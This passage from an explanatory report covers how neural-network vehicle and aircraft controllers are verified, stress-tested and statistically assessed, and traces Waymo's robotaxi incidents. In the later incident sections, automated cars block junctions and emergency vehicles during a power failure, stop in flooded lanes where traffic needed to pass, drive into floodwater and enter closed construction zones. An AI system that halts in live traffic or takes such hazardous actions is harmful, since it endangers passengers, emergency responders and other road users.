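Random simulation was much less effective at finding near-collisions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, it produced an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters. Even in 150 million encounters, the controlled aircraft never flew faster than 453 feet per second in a near-collision, whereas Bak and Tran found a case at 882.

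The near-collisions found under ideal assumptions remain possible when wind, delays and sensor errors are allowed, because the larger set of disturbances still includes calm air and perfect sensors. The proof for fast aircraft relies on the same assumptions and no longer holds once any of these disturbances is present. Neither result applies to the original table or to later versions of the networks.

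### TaxiNet

In TaxiNet, a network uses images of the runway from a camera on the wing of a taxiing aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A fixed rule then turns these estimates into a steering angle. In *SAVER* (2024) the rule is −0.74p − 0.44θ, so an aircraft 5 metres off centre and pointing 10 degrees away from the centreline steers back by 8.1 degrees.

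The camera makes the proof difficult because no equation gives the image it will record at a given position. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces the camera with a second network that generates runway images. Its inputs are the position, the heading and two numbers that vary the image's appearance. Joining this network to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which reachability tools can handle.

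The original work relied on large simplifications. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), it shrank colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16 and replaced the first image generator with a smaller one. It also assumed one command per second, during which an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second covers 5 metres. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) drops this last assumption. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes the joined network as a test problem, but only for single decisions. Tools must check that the network's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula, as with the 5-centimetre margin in the lane example.

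Definitions of safety also vary in this work. In the continuous-time analysis, safety means staying on the runway. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) counts an offset above 8 metres or a heading error above 35 degrees as a failure. *SAVER* tests whether an aircraft that starts 5 metres off centre will be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres, with a probability of at least 90%. With random noise on every pixel, the aircraft did not meet this requirement. The result is statistical, based on 381 sampled runs, but it includes a sensor disturbance.

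The two numbers that vary the image's appearance have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which shadows or weather a proof over their range covers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) therefore train an image generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so that the disturbance set is a stated range of conditions. They acknowledge that a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the generator represents it faithfully. For example, the set includes a wet runway that reflects the sky only if some input makes the generator produce one.

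The researchers compared the generated images with unseen ones for both taxiing and emergency braking, but ran their verification procedure only on braking. With an older generator of grey images, the procedure determined whether the system was safe from every starting state, whereas the best previous tool had left 38% of them undecided. With colour images and the researchers' own generator, it did so for over 80% of starting states. These figures include starting states from which the system fails, so they do not measure the share that is safe.

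### ARCH-COMP 2026

ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for verification tools, with a category for neural controllers in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The MonoRace drone's network is within those limits for neurons and hidden layers, but an end-to-end driving model is far too large.

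Judging by the individual tools' results, ten of the 12 problems have either a proof or a confirmed failure from at least one tool. For a cart that balances a pole, the only proof covers starting ranges cut to 40% of their original width. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem in which the speed limit depends on the distance. The solved problems are essentially the same as in 2025. The table shows some of the vehicle problems.

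| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.1 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Drone climbing 1 m | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | no result | unknown |
| Aeroplane holding its attitude | failure found | failure found | no result | failure found |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | no result | not proved |
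| Same robot, robust training | proved, 2 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 33 s | proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | no result | unknown |

To verify the drone's five-second flight, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only when every starting range was a hundred times narrower. The two robot rows show that training can make a proof easier. The robust controller was trained on sets of states instead of single states, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other robot controller.

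Disturbances play a very small part in these problems. Only one has an explicit disturbance term, an error of at most 0.0001 in a unicycle's acceleration. If the units are metric, the crosswind in the earlier example gives a car about 5,000 times as much acceleration. The cruise-control proof covers five seconds in which the car ahead brakes at about 2 metres per second squared, a quarter of the braking possible on a dry road.

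A relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend better shows how much the disturbance set matters. The pilot's aircraft is descending towards an intruder about 130 feet below, and the pilot may follow the advice more or less vigorously. CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the two aircraft stay apart for two of four rates of descent when the pilot always chose the middle response, but only for the slowest rate when the pilot always chose the response that brought the aircraft closer together.

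Timing assumptions can also reverse a result. Three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required range if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found that the pendulum reaches the range too late under the same controller.

### Monitoring the assumption

A proof applies only to the disturbance set and plant model it assumes. For instance, the proof that the lane-keeping car stays within 1 metre of the centre holds only for pushes of up to 0.5 metres and a car with normal grip. If ice halves the effect of the steering, the car can leave its lane even when every push is within that limit. A constant push of 0.5 metres then moves the car to 0.50, 0.88, 1.16, 1.37 and then 1.53 metres from the centre.

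One reply to this objection is that a proof, unlike a record of successful tests, states an assumed limit that a vehicle can check while it drives. The lane-keeping car could use a disturbance observer, which treats every prediction error as the effect of a push. On the ice, the observer's estimate would be 0.63 metres at the second step. This is above the assumed limit, and it comes three steps before the car crosses the line.

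The proof must also account for the monitor's errors. If the measured offset can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the estimated push can be wrong by 10 centimetres, and an alarm set at 0.5 metres will miss some pushes of up to 0.6 metres. Covering these missed pushes, and the small steering errors that a wrong offset causes, widens the guaranteed band from 1 metre to 1.25 metres either side of the centre.

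The alarm also comes only after the assumption has failed. If a car is already 1 metre off centre when it meets a sudden push of 1.2 metres, it is 1.7 metres off before the monitor can respond. Monitoring therefore requires another assumption about how suddenly disturbances can grow, and a fallback that works in the new conditions, since the original proof no longer applies.

Some assumptions are hard to monitor, such as an assumed level of grip during gentle driving. A monitor for TaxiNet would have to check whether the generator could have produced each camera image, and would face the same false alarms as other detectors of unfamiliar input. An aircraft with ACAS Xu can track an intruder and confirm that it has flown straight so far, but not that it will keep doing so. A failed traffic signal causes no prediction error for a monitor to detect.

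## Testing, simulation and statistical evidence

End-to-end driving models are far too large for current verification tools, so developers test them instead. A test requires only a working controller and something for it to control, which may be a simulator, a vehicle on a track or a car in traffic. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding any disturbance that causes a failure, finding the most likely one, and estimating how often failures will occur. A method designed for one of these purposes can give misleading results when used for another.

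### Random simulation

The simplest way to estimate a controller's failure probability is to run the simulator with disturbances drawn at random from a model and count the failures. If F is the true failure probability and N the number of runs, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 1/√(NF). Reducing that error to 10% therefore takes about 100/F runs.

Counting failures in simulation works well when they are fairly common. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reproduces FAA figures for ACAS Xa, which is related to ACAS Xu but designed for aircraft with pilots. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters, the two aircraft came dangerously close in 1.74 of every 10,000 with ACAS Xa, compared with 2.18 with the older system it replaces. The ACAS Xa rate corresponds to about 1,000 events, enough to measure it to within a few per cent.

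A car needs a very low failure probability per hazard because it meets so many hazards. Popov (2026), in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses drone recordings of German motorways in which a hazard arises about every 18 seconds of normal driving. If one in a million correctly detected hazards ends in an accident, his model gives the car about an 80% chance of an accident within 9,100 hours. Measuring that one-in-a-million probability to within 10% by random simulation would require about 100 million simulated hazards.

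### Searching for the most damaging disturbance

To find failures faster, a program can choose the disturbances, as in adversarial training but with a finished controller. Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, do this without access to the controller's code. Their program observes the controller's commands and picks disturbances that make the total cost J = Σ c(x(k), u(k)) as large as possible. They compare it with the best fixed disturbance rule π that anyone could have picked afterwards from a family Π:

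regret = max over π in Π of J(π) − J(program).

For linear plants with quadratic costs, regret over T steps provably grows roughly as √T at most, so the average shortfall per step approaches zero as T grows.

One study tested a program that generates disturbances on 11 random linear plants, scoring each source of disturbances relative to the most damaging one, which gets 1. Against a standard optimal controller, the program scored 1, sine waves 0.56, Gaussian noise 0.44 and random directions 0.33, although the Gaussian noise was slightly stronger on average. Surviving random noise is therefore a fairly weak test. A worst-case disturbance computed in advance from H-infinity theory scored 0.98, but it lost much of its effect in a drone simulator against PX4, a widely used autopilot, while the program remained effective. However, the program needs a model of the plant.

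*A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) describes a test that raises one disturbance, such as gust strength or payload, until the drone fails. As the payload grew, a fixed controller deteriorated badly while two adaptive controllers kept high success rates. Engineers can use the test to compare the breaking points of different controllers, but only for one disturbance at a time.

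### The likeliest path to failure

The most damaging disturbance may be too improbable to matter. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the likeliest sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure:

maximise p(w(0)|x(0)) · p(w(1)|x(1)) · … · p(w(T−1)|x(T−1)), subject to x(T) being a failure.

Here p is the probability density of each disturbance given the current state. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances and receives log p as its reward at each step, so maximising the sum of these rewards maximises the product of the densities. At the end, it receives a bonus if the controller failed, or a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed a failure.

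The lane-keeping example is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose the pushes are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, and the car starts at the centre. The most likely way to reach the lane edge in four steps is a gust that builds up, with pushes of 0.14, 0.28, 0.56 and 1.13 metres in the same direction. Each push is twice the one before because the car halves the effect of earlier pushes at every step. Testing only single gusts would miss this sequence, which has about 22 times the probability density of three calm steps followed by a single push of 1.5 metres.

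*Adaptive Stress Testing* searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with a prototype of ACAS Xa and found a near-collision in 18. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot takes to respond. It also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of these, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and advice to hold the same climb rate, a flaw the developers already knew about.

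These percentages are not collision rates, because the researchers started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to a near-collision and the program then chose the pilots' manoeuvres. A search that finds no failure does not show that an encounter is safe, because the program may have missed one. The disturbances came only from the pilots, with perfect sensors and no wind.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to a car with noisy sensors at a pedestrian crossing. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the search tends to return unavoidable failures and to find the same types repeatedly. They added knowledge about driving to the search, which then found a wider range of failures. In *How Do We Fail?* (2022), the search controls how bad weather affects lidar.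 In one failure, a vehicle accelerating straight ahead appeared to be turning across the tested car's path, which could make the car brake unnecessarily.

In a recent ship study, Sitorus and colleagues trained a program to steer two ships towards a third, which had an automatic collision-avoidance system. The program's reward discouraged abrupt changes of course. It caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations used in training. When they changed the avoidance system to turn left instead of right, the same program caused only 19 collisions. After further training on both versions, it caused 55. The drop to 19 was therefore mostly due to the program's unfamiliarity with the new version, not greater safety. A developer who reuses an old test program on updated software could mistake such a drop for a safety improvement.

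### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbances from a distribution q that produces more failures than the realistic distribution p. Each failure counts with a weight of p/q:

estimate of F = (1/N) · Σ fᵢ · p(wᵢ)/q(wᵢ),

where fᵢ is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one trip in 1,000 meets ice, and a car crashes on one in five icy trips but never on a dry road. The true crash probability is 0.0002 per trip. A tester puts ice on half of the simulated trips, so each icy trip has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 simulated trips, about 500 are icy and about 100 end in a crash, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002. The standard error is about 9.5% of the estimate. Simulation with ice on only one trip in 1,000 would need about 555,000 trips for the same precision.

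The saving depends on knowing where failures occur. If the car also crashes on one dry trip in 100,000, the 1,000 simulated trips will probably not include a dry crash. But each dry trip has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a single dry crash would make the estimate eleven times as large.

Feng and colleagues published the best-known application to driving in 2023. Simulated cars around the test vehicle mostly drove as people do, while a learned policy decided when one of them should make a dangerous manoeuvre. The researchers then weighted the results to correct the crash rate for these added manoeuvres. To make training feasible, they trained the policy only on moments that affected safety. They reported that tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic, which would reduce 275 million miles of driving to between 2,750 and 275,000. They also tested a real car in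 virtual traffic on motorway and city test tracks.

In 2024 Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles, proposed a two-part assessment that combines basic driving scenarios with accelerated testing. Accelerated tests give good evidence about how a controller handles other drivers' mistakes, but much less about how it handles wind, ice or failed signals, unless the tests also include a realistic distribution of those conditions.

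### When the disturbance model is wrong

Importance sampling reduces random error but cannot correct an error in p. If one trip in 100 meets ice, instead of the assumed one in 1,000, the crash probability in the example is ten times the estimate. The calculated standard error is still 9.5%, and more simulation would reduce it without correcting the estimate.

Estimated rates of rare failures are especially sensitive to errors in the assumed size of disturbances. With pushes that have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the lane-keeping car is outside its lane on about one step in 67,000. If the standard deviation is really 0.36 metres, which is 20% larger, the rate rises to one step in 3,200.

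Assumptions about timing matter even more. The 2018 version of adaptive stress testing assumes that disturbances at different times are independent. If the wind's push is instead constant within each journey and varies between journeys with the same standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the car settles outside its lane on 1.2% of journeys. A search that assumes independence would multiply the probabilities of the push at each step, and so rank this steady push as extremely unlikely.

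A disturbance missing from the assumed distribution p has zero weight in the estimated failure rate. However many times a tester simulates a flooded road, the failures add nothing to the estimate until someone assigns floods a probability.

### Checking a simulator against reality

Engineers usually validate a simulator in stages. First, they compare its parts with measurements, for example a tyre model with forces recorded on a test rig. They then replay the commands from a real drive and measure how far the simulated vehicle strays from the recorded path. Finally, they run the same scenarios on a track and in the simulator and compare the outcomes.

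Track tests are expensive, so the final comparison between simulator and track rarely covers many scenarios. A simulator that gets 5% of outcomes wrong would agree with the track in all 30 of 30 tests about a fifth of the time. Agreement also applies only to the conditions tested. For example, the linear tyre model described earlier would match every gentle test drive.

Popov considers missed accidents the most serious simulator error. If a simulator reproduces only one in five of the crashes that would happen on the road, a simulated rate of 2 per 10,000 trips means a real rate of 10 per 10,000. He notes that European rules require comparing simulators with real driving, but finds it unclear what the comparison should cover or what to do about discrepancies. He also questions testing based on a list of difficult scenarios, partly because passing a few tests justifies only low confidence.

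Feng and colleagues' track tests avoid part of the problem because a real car brakes and steers on a real surface. The virtual drivers around it may still behave unrealistically, and each test covers only the weather on that day.

### How many miles are enough

Public roads need no simulator, but failures there are rare. Suppose each mile independently has a small probability λ of a death. The probability of n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, or nearly e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the value of λ for which this probability is 5%:

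e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

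The test is also hard for a good fleet to pass. Over 275 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average and a 5% chance of none. A fleet five times as safe would still have a 45% chance of at least one death. The calculation also assumes the death rate, λ, stays constant, although developers update their software many times over such a distance.

### Using earlier evidence

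Bayesian inference can reduce the required distance by counting earlier evidence, such as track tests. The assessor expresses that evidence as a probability distribution for the accident rate λ, and each accident-free mile then shifts the distribution towards lower rates. Because the whole starting distribution is difficult to justify, researchers at City, University of London, developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial belief and assumes the least favourable distribution consistent with it.

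Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car causes at most a tenth of the human death rate. Let b be the human rate and a be b/10. After n miles without a death, the least favourable distribution puts 90% of the probability at a and 10% just above b. The assessor's confidence that the car is no worse than human drivers is then

0.9e^(−an) / [0.9e^(−an) + 0.1e^(−bn)].

This reaches 95% after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million, but nearly all of that reduction comes from the initial 90%, which needs to be justified.

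After a single death, confidence falls to zero unless the assessor has also specified a lowest possible rate. This happens because the least favourable distribution puts the 90% probability at a rate of exactly zero, which the death rules out. Popov reports a less extreme example, in which two accidents in 500 miles made the conservative method too pessimistic to be useful. With no accidents, it was slightly more optimistic than his own method. Popov is promoting that method as an alternative, and his main paper on it was still under review in April 2026.

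### Different operating conditions

Popov mainly objects that a single accident rate per mile doesn't distinguish between driving on a sunny day and driving in heavy rain. His method estimates an accident rate λᵢ for each operating condition i and, separately, the share Pᵢ of driving in that condition. The overall rate is Σ Pᵢλᵢ.

The table applies this to one of his hypothetical fleets, which drives 500 miles without an accident. It gives expected values calculated from his starting assumptions, with rates deliberately far higher than those of real cars.

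| Condition | Share before | Share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The estimated rate falls in every condition, but the overall rate rises because the cars drive much more in the most dangerous condition than the assessor expected. A method that counts only miles and accidents would have shown an improvement.

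The same calculation can be done for individual cars by applying the fleet's accident rates to each car's own mix of conditions. In the example, two cars with identical software have expected rates of 1.9 and 2.6 accidents per 1,000 miles. An operator could use this method to estimate the risk in a rainier city before moving there. But the sum includes only the listed conditions, so it leaves out unmodelled disturbances.

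### Disturbances shared by a whole fleet

All these calculations treat miles as independent, an assumption that fails when a whole fleet running the same software meets the same disturbance, such as a flood.

For disturbances such as floods, the number of places and years observed matters more than the number of miles driven. If a company operates in ten cities for three years without a harmful response to a flood, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such responses is about 3/30, or 0.1 per city-year. The limit is the same whether the cars drove 30 million miles or 3 billion. At that rate, a company operating in 50 cities would average five harmful responses a year.

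Even this may be too optimistic, because a city-year without a flood does not test the response to floods. If serious floods occurred in only six of the thirty city-years, one in each, the company has six successful responses. The 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a harmful response to the next flood is then 39%.

Partial correlation also removes most of the benefit of a large fleet. If the outcomes for any two of n cars have a correlation ρ, together they provide about as much information on the failure rate as

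n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent cars. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand cars count as about ten.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the largest set of crash comparisons, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the company's percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
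|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports it must file with the American road-safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. Peer-reviewed journals have published the method, but Waymo funds and conducts the work itself.

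The reduction in serious crashes is too large to be due to chance, although with only three events the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 99%. The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but the comparison does not answer their question about deaths because it counts deaths and serious injuries together.

The figure for all injuries includes a correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Some correction is clearly necessary, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit each city. On 24 September 2026, Waymo claimed that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. Without the correction, the number would be about 510. The words "at least" allow for crashes that injure several people, but not for uncertainty in the estimate of human crashes.

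The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using crashes from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that its researchers judged 22% of 736 crashes involving automated cars serious enough for a police report. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these more serious crashes, in about 50 million miles. Jacobs's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that results varied by city, with Waymo's rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. No other company published the mileage needed for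 a comparison.

Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objects that the study compares 89 Waymo crashes, including those with a human supervisor, with more than 24 million crashes by human drivers. The objection is weak because the uncertainty depends almost entirely on the smaller count. For the 64 driverless crashes, the 95% interval is about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, far below the human rate of 4.06. Jalopnik also criticises how the researchers sorted crashes. This did require judgement, but they would have had to wrongly exclude about 140 driverless Waymo crashes to cancel the difference.

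Jacobs points out that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human crashes, and that lower speeds generally make crashes less severe. Jacobs also notes that the average for human drivers includes drunk and tired ones, and that Waymo's cars had a larger share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did, although lidar and radar do not need daylight.

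Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars cope well with everyday disturbances in these cities. Gusts, potholes and wet bends would mostly cause crashes that involve no other vehicle, and Waymo had two such crashes with injuries, compared with 72 expected for human drivers. The large reductions in collisions at junctions and with pedestrians suggest that the cars also cope well with other people's ordinary mistakes.

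Less common conditions are harder to assess because the published comparison does not separate results by weather. If 1% of the miles were in heavy rain and included no serious crash, the 95% upper limit on the serious-crash rate in heavy rain would be 1.1 per million miles, about five times the human average for all weather. The five cities get no significant snow, so the data provide no evidence about driving in it.

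Crash counts are least informative about floods and city-wide signal failures. Each of these affects the whole fleet at once, so it provides only one observation, and much of the possible harm, such as a delayed ambulance, involves no collision.

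## What disturbances have done to vehicles in service

Crash counts give little information about floods and city-wide power failures, so tracing each event from the disturbance to the remedy is more useful. The best-documented cases involve Waymo, because it must file a public report with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, whenever it recalls its driving software.

### The San Francisco power failure

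On Saturday 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that 130,000 customers were affected. Traffic signals went dark on major roads. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of the crossing.

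The cars had read the signals correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote staff to confirm its choice, and they advise the car but don't drive it. That Saturday the requests came in so fast that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early deployment and found that they worked in smaller outages, but it had not planned for signals going dark across the city at the same time.

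Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is good evidence that the four-way-stop rule works at a single junction. But the company does not say how many cars got stuck, how long they waited or how many requests they sent. There could have been about seven blocked junctions, if one attempt in 1,000 ended in a blockage, or several hundred, if one in 20 did.

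The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said Waymo cars had blocked some emergency vehicles and that he had phoned the company's chief executive to have the cars taken off the streets. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to the depots in waves. Tow-truck operators told Axios they spent hours removing cars before the service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

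At first, outside experts suspected that the outage had cut the mobile-phone link between the cars and the staff. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, listed two other possibilities. The cars might have rejected the staff's advice, or the company might have managed the queue of requests badly, which could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Waymo's account confirms a queue but doesn't mention the phone network, so a lost link may also have made things worse. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff would then have to release the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

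Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and it promised better emergency planning. California has since added rules. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that operators must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and that officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. These electronic orders need a working link to the cars, which a long power failure may cut.

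Police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions during the outage. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet because cars did not always stay stopped for such hand signals. A city-wide power failure therefore exposes cars to officers' hand signals as well as dark traffic lights, and a car that treats every dark junction as a four-way stop could drive off against an officer's instructions.

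### Water on the road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

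Detection worked at least in part, but the car took the wrong action. On a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car travelling at 64 km/h needs about 50 metres to stop, including half a second to react. The filing does not give the car's distance from the water when it detected it, but it describes the defect as slowing without stopping and does not mention late detection or weak brakes.

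Slowing down on a wet road reduces the risk of aquaplaning, but it does little about deep water. For a 2.2-tonne car with a flat underside of 7.5 square metres, 17 centimetres above the road, every 10 centimetres of water above the underside produces a lift equal to the weight of 0.75 tonnes. In water 35 centimetres deep, the tyres carry about two-fifths of the car's weight and can resist a sideways force of roughly 3,300 newtons, while a current of 2 metres per second pushes with about 1,700. If the water is 7 centimetres deeper, the push rises to about 2,350 newtons, the tyres can resist only about 1,300, and the current carries the car away whatever the controller does. The extra depth is hard to detect because cameras and lidar mostly measure the surface of muddy water, not the road beneath it.

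Waymo responded the same day with weather-related controls and map changes that kept its cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. On 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain but did not change what a car does when it meets a flood, so it depended on predicting where the water would be.

Several cars encountered floodwater anyway. Traffic Technology Today describes a car that stalled in Austin, and AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) covers the Atlanta incidents. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) attributes the San Francisco count to the mayor.

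| Date in 2026 | City | Event | Interim remedy in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April | San Antonio | crews pulled an empty car from high water | no |
| 20 April | San Antonio | flood carried an empty car into a creek | no |
| Early May | Austin | car stalled in water on a main road | yes |
| About 20 May | Atlanta | one car stalled with water near its headlights; another drove through several flooded roads and stranded a journalist | yes |
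| 18 November | San Francisco | at least five cars stuck in flooded streets | yes, or a later remedy |

After the Atlanta events, Waymo suspended its service in six southern cities. The recall concerned only "higher speed" roads, a term the filing doesn't define, so the Atlanta and Austin cars may have been on streets that the interim limits left open. If so, Waymo had based those limits too closely on the accident that preceded them.

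The storm of 18 November brought 58.7 millimetres of rain to central San Francisco, nearly the city's average for the whole of November. Infobae reports that Waymo had followed the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before it suspended service shortly after 11 a.m. One car stopped at Oak and Cole Streets in the lane with the shallowest water and blocked the way through. Another was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. A passenger at Fell Street and Masonic Avenue waited half an hour while other drivers honked, until remote staff moved her car into the right-hand lane.

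In April a car drove into a flood when it should have stopped, whereas some of the November cars seem to have stopped where human drivers wanted to get through. SFist speculated in May that the April car's software overcorrected for older versions, which sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles. If cars can't measure the water's depth, a more cautious threshold for stopping keeps some of them out of deep water but causes more blockages.

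It is unclear which software the cars were using in November. Waymo's May filing described the final remedy as still in development, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter to the company dated 11 May, required an amended report describing that remedy. Neither document gives a completion date, so we cannot tell from them whether the final remedy was in place on 18 November. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) mentions a software update that addressed the flooding problem, but the only measures NHTSA recorded in May were tighter weather limits and new maps.

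Before the next storm, Waymo stopped the Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, after several days of talks with the city. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews. Waymo had already paused once for a flash-flood warning, on Christmas Day 2025. Pausing is the most reliable of these remedies when the forecast is accurate, but it does not test how the cars would cope with a burst water main on a dry day.

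### Closed freeway lanes

Unlike a flood, a lane closure changes only what the car should do. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, introduced what it called operational mitigations, and then lifted the restriction. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

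Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second fault would lead a car to treat a gap between cones as an escape route. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes a passenger who rode in May, who remembered signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and said that the car sped up.

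The recall, decided on 8 June, covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA noted that Waymo was restricting freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began to resume freeway service on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the software. For this recall, unlike the flood recall, an amended report states what the final remedy was and when the cars received it.

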